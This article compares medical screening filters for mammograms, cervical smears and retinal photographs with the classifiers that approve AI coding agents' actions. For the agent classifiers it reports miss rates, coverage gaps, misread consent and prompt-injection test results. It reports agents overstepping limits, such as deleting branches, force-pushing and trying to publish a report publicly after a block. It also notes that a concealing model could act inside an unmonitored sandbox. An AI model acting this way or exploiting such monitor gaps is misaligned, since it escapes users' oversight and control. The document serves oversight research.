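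The MASAI results are also a reason not to assume that the extra cancers found in Córdoba and the ones missed were equally harmful. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but the women had only 11 fewer interval cancers in the next two years. Some of the other 65 may be slow-growing tumours that would have come to light later, and some might never have caused symptoms. So the 54 additional detections in Córdoba may prevent much less harm than 54 cancers would usually cause. Some of the 11 cancers that the software cleared there may also have been slow-growing. Until researchers know how the two groups compare in severity, subtracting 11 from 54 doesn't measure the net reduction in harm.

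### Cervical smears

Laboratories had already faced this choice with cervical smears, where a specialist called a cytoscreener searches a slide of cells for signs of abnormality. FocalPoint, a machine from the American company Becton Dickinson, ranks the slides by how abnormal they appear and puts about a fifth of them in a category called "No Further Review". A laboratory can report those slides as normal without anyone looking at them.

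*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) tested it alongside a second system in a trial of samples from 72,837 women, nearly all from routine screening in Greater Manchester. Cytoscreeners read 24,566 of the slides only by hand. The other 48,271 were read both by hand and with automation, in which the machine showed the cytoscreener the parts of the slide most likely to be abnormal. If the two results differed, doctors acted on the worse one. The researchers looked for moderate or severe precancerous changes and cancers, together called CIN2+.

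The assisted readings were 8% less sensitive than manual ones. In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the cytoscreener the abnormal cells, but the cytoscreener hadn't recognised them. Cytoscreeners also found the work more monotonous. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing assisted reading, even though it let people read 60% to 80% more slides a day.

Clearing slides unread worked much better. The "No Further Review" category covered 22% of slides but only 3.1% of the detected CIN2+. Kitchener and colleagues calculated that it would have missed less than 1% of CIN2+ if laboratories had used it only for routine screening samples. The trial also included some samples from clinics that investigate women with suspected abnormalities, where disease is more common. A laboratory can keep those samples for human review without improving the machine.

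This is the reverse of Córdoba, where the gain came from the software's help to readers and clearing cases caused the loss. How well software clears cases is separate from how well it helps people read the rest, so a trial that reports only the combined result can mislead about either.

After accounting for the savings in staff time and the cost of the equipment, the researchers found that reading every slide by hand was the better choice only for a health service willing to pay £2,500 for each additional case of CIN2+ detected. This applies the cost rule to a whole category of items. They noted that the system could still save money if laboratories kept a quick manual check of the cleared slides for quality control.

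Within months, the NHS Cancer Screening Programmes had approved "No Further Review" for use in the UK, according to LabMedica's *Automated Cervical Cancer Screening Technology Identifies "All Clear" Samples* (July 2011). Source BioScience, the British diagnostics company that announced the approval, said that up to 25% of samples would need no human examination. England and Wales carried out more than 3.6 million tests in 2009/10, so full use could have removed as many as 900,000 slides a year from human review.

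### Retinal photographs in Scotland

Scotland has used such a filter for well over a decade. People with diabetes can lose their sight when damaged blood vessels leak or grow abnormally in the retina, at the back of the eye. Treatment works best before they notice any symptoms, so the health service regularly photographs their retinas. A program called iGradingM detects microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of damage. It clears good-quality photographs that show no disease, and people grade the rest.

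The Scottish system began in 2011 according to Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues (2025), or in 2012 according to WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* (2020). WHO reports that the system clears about 40% of patients, who return for screening in one or two years. Up to three levels of human graders assess the others.

This filter's misses tend to be mild because an eye with advanced disease usually has many visible signs, and the software needs to detect only one of them to keep the case for a person. Goatman, Charnley and colleagues (2011) tested the software on 8,271 screening visits in London in *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*. The version that looked only for microaneurysms in one photograph of each eye cleared 38.1% of visits. It kept for human review 91.9% of the visits with any retinopathy, 98.5% of those that needed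 referral, and all 192 with either of the two most advanced grades of disease. By contrast, the chest X-ray software in Denmark missed more critical findings than the radiologists' reports did.

The missed cases that needed referral all involved possible damage near the centre of the retina, which usually progresses slowly. Outside graders confirmed 14 of these misses across the four versions that Goatman and colleagues tested. Of the 11 patients with follow-up information, one needed laser treatment, 10 months after the screening. A second photograph of each eye would have caught five more of these cases, but people would have had to grade 688 more visits, or about 138 for each extra case found.

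The filters for breast, cervical and eye screening cleared very different shares of their cases. One way to compare them is to divide the share of diseased cases each filter cleared by the share of all cases it cleared. Clearing cases at random would give 100%.

| | Items cleared | Known disease cleared | Misses relative to random clearing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mammograms and tomosynthesis, Córdoba | 63.6% | 5.6% | 9% |
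| Cervical smears, Manchester | 22% | 3.1% | 14% |
| Retinal photographs, London | 38.1% | 1.5% | 4% |

All three filters sorted cases far better than chance. The table doesn't rank them by safety, because the figures include only disease that somebody found, and missing a breast cancer isn't equivalent to missing a retinal change that the next screening will probably pick up.

### How Scotland checks its filter

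WHO reports that the Scottish programme checks the software's results continuously and also tests it twice a year. In these tests, the software and every human grader grade the same set of up to 100 images. The human graders have about a month and must meet set standards. Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston (2015) add in *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme* that senior eye doctors review 500 random images from each human grader every year.

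*Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an external review for the UK National Screening Committee, which advises British ministers on screening, gives results from the shared tests. The organisers deliberately included many difficult and serious cases, so 583 of the 743 images used to calculate the software's accuracy were classed as diseased or ungradable. The software retained 542 of these, a sensitivity of 93.0%, compared with 95.8% for human graders.

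The review also gives the accuracy of the whole Scottish process on these images, after people had graded whatever the software retained.

| | Software alone | Software, then human graders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Diseased or ungradable images identified | 542 of 583 | 541 of 583 |
| False alarms among the other images | 61 of 160 | 16 of 160 |

The human graders removed 45 of the 61 false alarms but couldn't catch any of the 41 cases the software had missed, because they never saw those images. They also missed one case that the software had flagged.

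A test with selected images is good for detecting when a filter has got worse, because it includes enough images showing disease to measure sensitivity twice a year. It doesn't measure how often the software wrongly clears patients in ordinary use, so a spot check is needed for that.

The rest of the UK still relies on human graders. The review describes a test of eight newer programs on about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. All eight at least matched the first human grader on the two most advanced grades of disease, but only three did so for all cases that needed referral. One of those three, from NEC, had a sensitivity of 98.7% but cleared only 30.5% of the visits that didn't need referral. For some of the eight, sensitivity for referral also varied by more than seven percentage points between ethnic groups, mostly because of differences in detecting milder disease. Screening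 staff who know only a filter's average sensitivity might therefore not realise that it misses more disease in one group of patients than in another.

This test may have overstated the software's false alarms. When the first human grader called a photograph normal, usually no second person checked it, and the first grader's verdict became the reference standard. If the software correctly flagged disease that the grader had missed in such a photograph, the flag counted as a false alarm.

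### Where unread clearance has approval

Approval applies to a particular product and use, so a hospital can't copy a screening strategy just because a trial of it succeeded. In a disclaimer in its March 2026 article, ScreenPoint says that neither Transpara's FDA clearance nor its European CE certificate covers autonomous or rule-out use. A hospital that adopted the Córdoba strategy with Transpara under either approval would be using it outside its approved purpose.

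Other products do have European certification for rule-out, including ChestLink for chest X-rays and Vara's system for mammograms. ScreenPoint's disclaimer shows that a CE mark for assisting radiologists doesn't automatically extend to replacing them.

In the United States, the FDA's 2020 rule on triage software doesn't cover products that remove cases from the reading queue. Software has taken on a larger role in eye screening, where the FDA has approved the program IDx-DR. In a study of 900 people in primary care, it identified 91% of patients with diabetic eye disease that needed referral, according to *Testing a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*.

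The UK committee's review describes how this worked in a Stanford programme at seven primary care sites. Of 1,222 consecutive patients, 1,042 had no in-person eye examination afterwards, and the software had given most of these a negative result. Among the 80 patients who had both a software result and an examination, the software found 21 of 22 cases, a sensitivity of about 95%. This figure is weak evidence about the people the software cleared, because so few of them had the examination that would have revealed a miss.

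In the UK, approval differs between screening programmes and between nations. In 2011, the NHS approved clearing cervical smears without a human reader, and Scotland relies on the same approach for eye screening. The National Screening Committee, however, doesn't currently recommend automated grading for eye screening in the UK. In breast screening, a British trial of an AI-assisted tool, EDITH, is about to begin recruiting patients, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*.

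The March 2026 review for the committee concluded that the evidence now justifies trying eye-screening software in routine care. It found no trial of the software's effect on patients' health and no recent British study of its costs. Under the proposal for England, people would grade every photograph that the software flagged or couldn't assess, along with a random 10% of those it cleared. English programmes already recheck 10% of the photographs that a first human grader calls normal. The reviewers suggest rechecking a higher share of those the software clears, at least at first, in case it misses disease that threatens sight.

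## Classifiers that approve AI agents' actions

Filters for coding agents clear a much larger share of what they check than the medical filters do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, all offer such filters. Anthropic and OpenAI have published how often theirs missed harmful actions in tests.

### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, an action classifier replaces approval prompts. Every action the agent proposes goes through a fixed sequence of checks, and most never reach the classifier.

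Claude Code first checks an action against rules. A built-in list allows tools that can't change anything, such as those that read a file or search its text. Users can add rules that allow a particular command, forbid it or require their approval each time. A matching rule usually determines what happens, so a project's test command that a developer has allowed runs without further checks.

If no rule applies, Claude Code allows most edits to files inside the project folder. Anthropic reasons that developers can review these edits later through version control, and that checking each one would slow down routine coding. In the current version, edits to certain protected files go to the classifier instead, according to Anthropic's guide *Permission modes*.

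The classifier also checks nearly all other actions, including shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project folder and launching further agents. It is itself a language model, and it works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no to whether the action should be blocked, and it is instructed to err towards blocking. If it answers no, the action runs. If it answers yes, it moves to the second stage, where it gets the same information and is asked to reason before deciding. The system blocks the action only if the second answer is also yes.

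The user in the deleted-branches incident had asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Anthropic designed auto mode to block such a deletion because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps hostile text from web pages away from the classifier. Anthropic also found that including the explanations and output made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorised.

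The drawback is that the classifier can't check some facts. If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts. Claude Code now checks for uncommitted work before a command that could discard it, and gives the classifier the result.

The classifier checks an action against a list of block rules, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. The block rules cover actions such as destroying data, switching off security logs and changing systems that other people use. By default, the classifier trusts only the project folder and the repositories connected to it. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that the classifier will therefore block an upload to a company's own cloud storage until someone lists that storage as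 trusted.

### What the second stage costs

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on two sets of harmful actions. One set held 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The other held 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company.

| | Harmless actions blocked (real traffic) | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
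|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but raises the miss rate on real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. With only 52 cases, that is a rise from three or four misses to about nine, so the true rates are uncertain.

The misses increase because the second stage sees only what the first has flagged. It can overturn a correct flag, but it can't recover a harmful action that the first stage let through. The human graders in Scotland's eye screening programme were in the same position, since they never saw the 41 cases that the software had missed. For two stages in series:

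combined sensitivity = sensitivity of the first stage × share of the harmful actions it flags that the second stage also blocks

The first stage flagged 93.4% of the overeager actions, and the two stages together blocked 83%. The second stage must therefore have blocked about 89% of the overeager actions it received, since 0.934 × 0.89 is about 0.83. The first stage also flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second upheld about 5% of those flags, so the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

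The second factor in the formula has to be measured on harmful actions that the first stage flagged. If a developer tests the second stage on all harmful actions instead, multiplying the two sensitivities gives the right answer only if the stages make their mistakes independently. Two stages with 90% sensitivity each would then catch 81% of harmful actions. If they tend to miss the same actions, the combined sensitivity will be higher, but it can't exceed that of the weaker stage, which is 90% here.

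Whether the second stage is worth its extra misses depends on how bad a false block is. For the company whose agents propose 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, suppose that every action reaches the classifier and the published rates hold.

| | Harmless actions blocked per day | Harmful actions cleared per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 849 | 0.7 |
| Both stages | 40 | 1.7 |

The second stage prevents about 809 false blocks a day and lets through about one more harmful action, which is about 780 false blocks prevented per additional miss. A false block does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way after one retry. If each false block costs 10 cents, the second stage saves more than it loses only when the average missed action does less than $78 of damage, and many of the actions on Anthropic's block list could do far more.

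A better argument for the second stage is that false blocks also bring back the approval prompts once a session reaches the limit of 20 blocks. An agent doing nothing harmful would reach that limit after about 235 checks with the first stage alone and about 5,000 with both stages. A designer could still make the stricter first verdict final for the most damaging types of action, such as deleting a database, and use both stages for the rest.

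In Anthropic's tests, auto mode cleared 99.6% of harmless actions but missed 17% of overeager ones. The chest X-ray filters have nearly the opposite tradeoff. ChestLink missed only about 1% of abnormal films but cleared only about a quarter of the normal ones.

### Misread consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. These actions included deletions and force-pushes, which overwrite the history of a shared branch.

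In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The classifier treated this as permission to force-push, though the request didn't mention it. Approval of a similar action earlier in the session can mislead the classifier in the same way.

The classifier should still consider consent, because users sometimes want a dangerous action. Anthropic tried a version that was given only the agent's commands, not the user's messages. It had the lowest miss rate of the versions tested, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic also tried changing the classifier's instructions and found no change that did more good than harm.

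Under Anthropic's current guide, a user's message counts as consent only if it describes the exact action, so "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. An approval normally covers one action, and the classifier should block the next one unless the user has given standing permission. These rules leave less room for interpretation, but a language model still has to apply them correctly.

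Anthropic has made user consent irrelevant for one category of action, sending private code or passwords outside the company, which the classifier should never approve. This prevents errors from misreading consent, though the classifier can still miss actions that belong in the category. A user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The classifier also has to interpret restrictions. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. However, when Claude Code shortens the record of a long conversation, the restriction can disappear with the message that contained it. A rule in the settings file is safer because Claude Code applies it before the classifier runs.

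When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a miss rate of 81.0%. They say this doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 17% because the workloads differ. A company whose developers give their agents vague instructions should therefore expect a higher miss rate than the one in Anthropic's table.

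### Auto-review in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what its commands can reach. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in chosen folders and run local commands, but it can't use the network. An action that needs more access requires approval. In Auto-review mode, a second AI agent gives or refuses that approval in place of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

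| What happened to the action | Number |
|---|---:|
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Needed approval, and the reviewing agent gave it | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex continued in a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Codex interrupted users three times with Auto-review, compared with the 720 times it would have with manual approval. The reviewing agent denied seven actions, but that number doesn't show how many harmful actions it approved.

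OpenAI needed actions known to be harmful to measure misses, but its real traffic contained too few, so Trębacz and colleagues relied largely on synthetic cases. They report recall, another name for sensitivity.

| Test | Type of cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---:|
| Overeager actions | Synthetic | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions in material the agent reads) | Synthetic | 99.3% |
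| MonitoringBench, hard version | Whole sessions from a benchmark | 96.1% |

The 99.3% sensitivity covers three kinds of attack: running hostile code, stealing secrets and uploading data. In a footnote, Trębacz and colleagues report that sensitivity falls to 90.2%, and the miss rate rises from 0.7% to 9.8%, when they count all categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering. They say the reviewing agent allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. As with the extra ribs in the chest X-ray studies, the result depends heavily on what counts as harmful.

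For the MonitoringBench figure, the reviewing agent passes if it would reject at least one action in the session, which is easier than catching each harmful action. If a session contained five harmful actions and the agent had an independent 50% chance of catching each one, it would catch at least one in 97% of such sessions, though some of the others might already have run.

OpenAI's product caught 90.3% of overeager actions and Anthropic's auto mode caught 83%, but these rates can't show which product misses fewer, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. Anthropic's classifier did better on synthetic data leaks, catching 94.3%, than on real overeager actions.

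OpenAI also tested the reviewing agent on real requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. This is only a rough measure of specificity, because some of those requests may have been harmful.

The two companies also give their classifiers different information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent can see tool output and the messages that Codex shows the user, and it can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. It can therefore check some things that auto mode's classifier has to guess. But it also sees material that Anthropic withholds from its own classifier so that neither the agent nor a hostile web page can influence the verdict.

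Cursor's classifier can also inspect files before deciding. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. Cursor tested it on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' sessions and on synthetic dangerous cases. Gomes and McPeak don't report its sensitivity, which can't be inferred from the 4% block rate.

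### Coverage

The published miss rates apply to harmful actions that a classifier has examined. A harmful action that runs under an "allow" rule or inside a sandbox never gets that far. Coverage is the share of harmful actions that reach the classifier, and it limits what the whole system can catch:

system sensitivity = coverage × classifier sensitivity

Suppose a company's agents propose 300 harmful actions a month, 80% of them reach the classifier, and the classifier catches 90% of those. The classifier receives 240 and blocks 216, so the system's sensitivity is 72%. Of the 84 harmful actions that go ahead, the classifier misses 24 and never receives the other 60.

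| Coverage | Classifier sensitivity | System sensitivity | Harmful actions that go ahead per month |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 84 |
| 80% | 99% | 79% | 62 |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 44 |

In this example, raising coverage to 95% prevents about twice as many harmful actions as raising the classifier's sensitivity to 99%. At 80% coverage, even a perfect classifier would leave 60 harmful actions a month. A company that can tolerate only one a month needs coverage of at least 99.7%, however good its classifier is.

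The formula assumes that harmful actions go ahead if they don't reach the classifier. But rules block some of these actions, and the company should count them among the actions the system stops.

Coverage is the share of harmful actions that the classifier reviews, which can differ from the share of all actions it reviews. Auto-review examined only 7.2% of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot, but its coverage would be 100% if nothing harmful happened inside the sandbox. To estimate coverage, a company has to look for harmful actions both among those that skipped the classifier and among those it approved.

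Harm that the classifier doesn't catch may be less severe on average. A command inside the sandbox can't upload files if the sandbox has no network access, and developers can usually reverse an edit to a file under version control. But an agent can still damage files it has permission to edit, and not every project file has a backup. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model that hides its intentions could act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk.

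Users can reduce the classifier's coverage without realising it. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands. Some rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost any code, so the most dangerous commands would bypass the classifier. Claude Code ignores these broad rules while auto mode is on and restores them when the user leaves it. Narrow rules, such as one that allows a particular test command, stay in force. Users can also choose a setting that sends all shell commands to the classifier.

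The Codex guide likewise advises against rules that allow every command beginning with a common word such as "python". Within OpenAI, administrators set the sandbox limits, the permitted commands and the websites that Codex can reach, and staff can't override these requirements (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also logs the agents' actions and the approval decisions, so its security team can investigate actions that the reviewing agent approved or never saw.

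An outside test suggests that a whole system can perform differently from its classifier. Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex with full access, and 5.83% with Auto-review. That is about 137 and 42 of the 720 attempts, so Auto-review reduced successful attacks by roughly 69%. This is far below the 99.3% that OpenAI measured on its own synthetic cases.

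Lower coverage could explain part of the gap, but the tests also used different attacks and different models. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards, which could change the result.

None of the attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because even without it, recent Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks.

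### After a block

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials.

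Claude Code pauses auto mode and shows an ordinary approval prompt after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Users can't change either limit, but they can open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one without waiting for the agent to reach a limit.

Three blocks in a row are unlikely to be a coincidence. If false alarms were independent and occurred 0.4% of the time, three particular harmless actions in a row would all be blocked only about once in 16 million tries. More often, the agent keeps trying something the classifier doesn't allow, or the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. Anthropic says missing information is the usual reason. A person can settle either case, but these limits don't protect against harmful actions that the classifier approves, because they count only blocks.

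Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after 10 among the last 50 reviews in that turn. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but OpenAI still sends the retry to the reviewing agent. That agent can refuse it again if its policy doesn't let users override that type of denial.

Unattended jobs may have nobody to ask. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a job when it reached either limit. Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue with the rest of the task. This makes long jobs more likely to finish, but an agent that is repeatedly blocked no longer has to stop.

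The number of blocks doesn't show whether a classifier is blocking the right actions. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless checks each would include at least one false block. Gusto would have to review the blocks to know whether they were useful.

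Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro built a prototype that worked more like the medical filters. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person over Slack. The engineer dropped the project when auto mode became available.

Some users still review certain actions themselves. One Gusto engineer leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand, after weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. Users can also write a rule that requires approval for a particular command, which is less demanding than checking every action. Claude Code applies that rule before the classifier, so a person sees every matching action even if the classifier would have approved it. Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

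### Changes since the launch

Auto mode began as an optional research preview. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA*. By 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Unattended jobs still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

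On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The error rates it has published come from Claude Code and may not hold in other apps, where people ask for different things and harmful actions take different forms.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. Across the shared attacks and a second set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

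On the second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one caught. As in the Córdoba trial, someone looking only at the improved total would not see the new losses. If the old version missed 12 of 100 attacks, the new one would catch about six of those 12 and miss about two of the other 88. A company that updates its classifier should therefore check whether the new misses are more serious than the old ones.

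The classifier's miss rate fell to 7% on attacks that Apollo designed to make it fail, and Anthropic warns against treating that figure as the rate for real traffic. Auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands in a study with 1,053 paid testers, but those commands were planted, so the result doesn't show the miss rate on real actions either. Anthropic measured the 17% miss rate on real overeager actions when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5.

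## Comparing the filter with the human reviewer it replaces

How much harm a filter adds depends on both its miss rate and the reviewer it replaces, because a harmful action that the reviewer would have let through anyway isn't an extra loss. Auto mode's 17% miss rate on real overeager actions would be much worse than a reviewer who catches everything, but it could be an improvement on users who approve prompts without reading them.

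### Gross, net and adjusted misses

Bernstein and colleagues count a filter's misses in three ways. Gross misses are all the harmful items that the filter clears. Net misses are the ones among them that the reviewer would have caught. Adjusted misses also allow for people reading the retained items better than before, since they have fewer to read and more of them are harmful:

adjusted misses = net misses − retained harmful items that reviewers used to miss and now find

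Dividing each count by the number of cleared items gives the gross, net and adjusted false omission rates.

To count net misses, a researcher has to know what the reviewer would have done. The mammogram records include this because radiologists had already read every image, catching 716 of the 864 cancers and missing 148. The filter in the simulation was Mirai, an open-source model that scores a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next year. The two thresholds in the table are the cautious and higher cut-offs described earlier.

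| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mammograms cleared | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Gross misses | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, radiologists had also missed | 19 | 82 |
| Net misses | 30 | 141 |
| Adjusted misses, if radiologists find 30% of the retained cancers they used to miss | 9 fewer than before | 121 |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| Net false omission rate | 0.07% | 0.17% |
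| Adjusted false omission rate | about 0% | 0.14% |

At the higher threshold, the 141 net misses would reduce the share of cancers that screening catches from 83% to 67%, if radiologists read the retained images no better than before. At the lower threshold, the share would fall to 79%.

Net misses also rise faster than the number of mammograms cleared. At a threshold of 0.05, the filter clears 41,127 mammograms, with one net miss per 1,371. Raising the threshold to 0.20 clears another 44,093 but adds 111 net misses, or one per 397. A hospital might reasonably accept the first rate but not the second.

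Replacing the reviewer also removes some of the reviewer's false alarms. Radiologists had recalled women without cancer 9,176 times, and in 5,803 of those cases the mammogram scored 0.20 or lower. A filter at that threshold would have spared those women further tests.

The numbers come from one American institution, and every cancer counts equally, whatever its type or stage. Mirai was at a disadvantage because it analysed only two-dimensional images, while radiologists had tomosynthesis for some of the women.

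### The claim of no added misses

Bernstein and colleagues estimate that the filter would cause no additional missed cancers at the 0.05 threshold. This estimate depends on radiologists finding 30% of the 129 cancers they used to miss among the retained mammograms. That would add about 39 detections, more than offsetting the 30 net misses. No measurement supports the 30% figure, which the researchers call hypothetical. They say the true rate is unknown and also try 10%, 50% and 70%. At 10%, radiologists would find only 13 more cancers, and screening would miss 17 more cancers with the filter than without it.

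It is more useful to calculate from the published counts how much radiologists would have to improve for the filter to break even at each threshold.

| Threshold | Mammograms cleared | Net misses | Retained cancers that radiologists had missed | Share they would have to find to break even |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.03 | 21% | 11 | 142 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 0.09 | 53% | 65 | 104 | 63% |
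| 0.12 | 61% | 93 | 91 | Impossible |
| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 66 | Impossible |

At thresholds of 0.12 and above, even perfect reading of the retained mammograms couldn't make up for the cancers the filter loses. Raising the threshold causes more net misses and leaves fewer overlooked cancers among the retained images for radiologists to find.

The break-even shares are probably too low, because some of the cancers that radiologists had missed may not have been visible yet. If a third of the 129 were invisible, radiologists would have to find 35% of the rest to break even at the 0.05 threshold.

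Bernstein and colleagues suggest that regulators could set the threshold where adjusted misses reach zero, after a study comparing radiologists with and without the filter has measured how much they improve. Until a hospital has run such a study, it should base its plans on the net misses.

### People and a classifier judging the same commands

Anthropic's coding study allows the same accounting for an action classifier. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

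The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, so both blocked the other 137. The testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed, and neither blocked the remaining 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
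| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier had 116 gross misses but only 6 net misses. Replacing these testers with the classifier would have lost 6 blocks and gained 800.

As with the mammograms, people did worst on the cases the software missed. The testers blocked 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. Having the testers check every command the classifier allowed would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

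Every planted command was dangerous, so the study can't provide a false omission rate or show how often the testers or the classifier would have blocked harmless work.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue can't fully explain the missed commands, because testers approved about 83% of them even early in a session.

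### A weak reviewer makes any filter look safe

Almost any filter would have stopped more dangerous commands than these testers did. A filter that blocked half of all commands at random would have stopped about 527 of the 1,053 dangerous ones, with about 72 net misses. It would still have been useless, because it would also have blocked half of all harmless commands.

The 6 net misses therefore depend as much on the testers as on the classifier. Suppose stronger reviewers had judged the same commands and had done equally well on those the classifier blocked and those it allowed.

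| Reviewer | Dangerous commands the reviewer approves | Net misses if the classifier takes over | Total misses with the classifier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Testers in the study (13.6% blocked) | 910 | 6 | 116 |
| Hypothetical reviewer who blocks 60% | 421 | 70 | 116 |
| Hypothetical reviewer who blocks 95% | 53 | 110 | 116 |

The classifier still does better than the reviewer who blocks 60% of dangerous commands, though with many more net misses. Replacing the reviewer who blocks 95% would more than double the number of dangerous commands that go ahead. The classifier breaks even with a reviewer who blocks 89%.

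Some people review much better than the testers did. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or deny 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. Reviewing was much easier in Yan's study, however. It took less than two and a half minutes, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach.

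Anthropic's testers may also have been worse reviewers than ordinary users, because they had no project of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in visual search, a related task, people miss fewer rare targets when they care about the task.

But developers working on real projects don't always review actions carefully before approving them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code. The share was higher among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't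 (43%). These are self-reports from volunteers, so they don't show how many dangerous commands the developers would have blocked.

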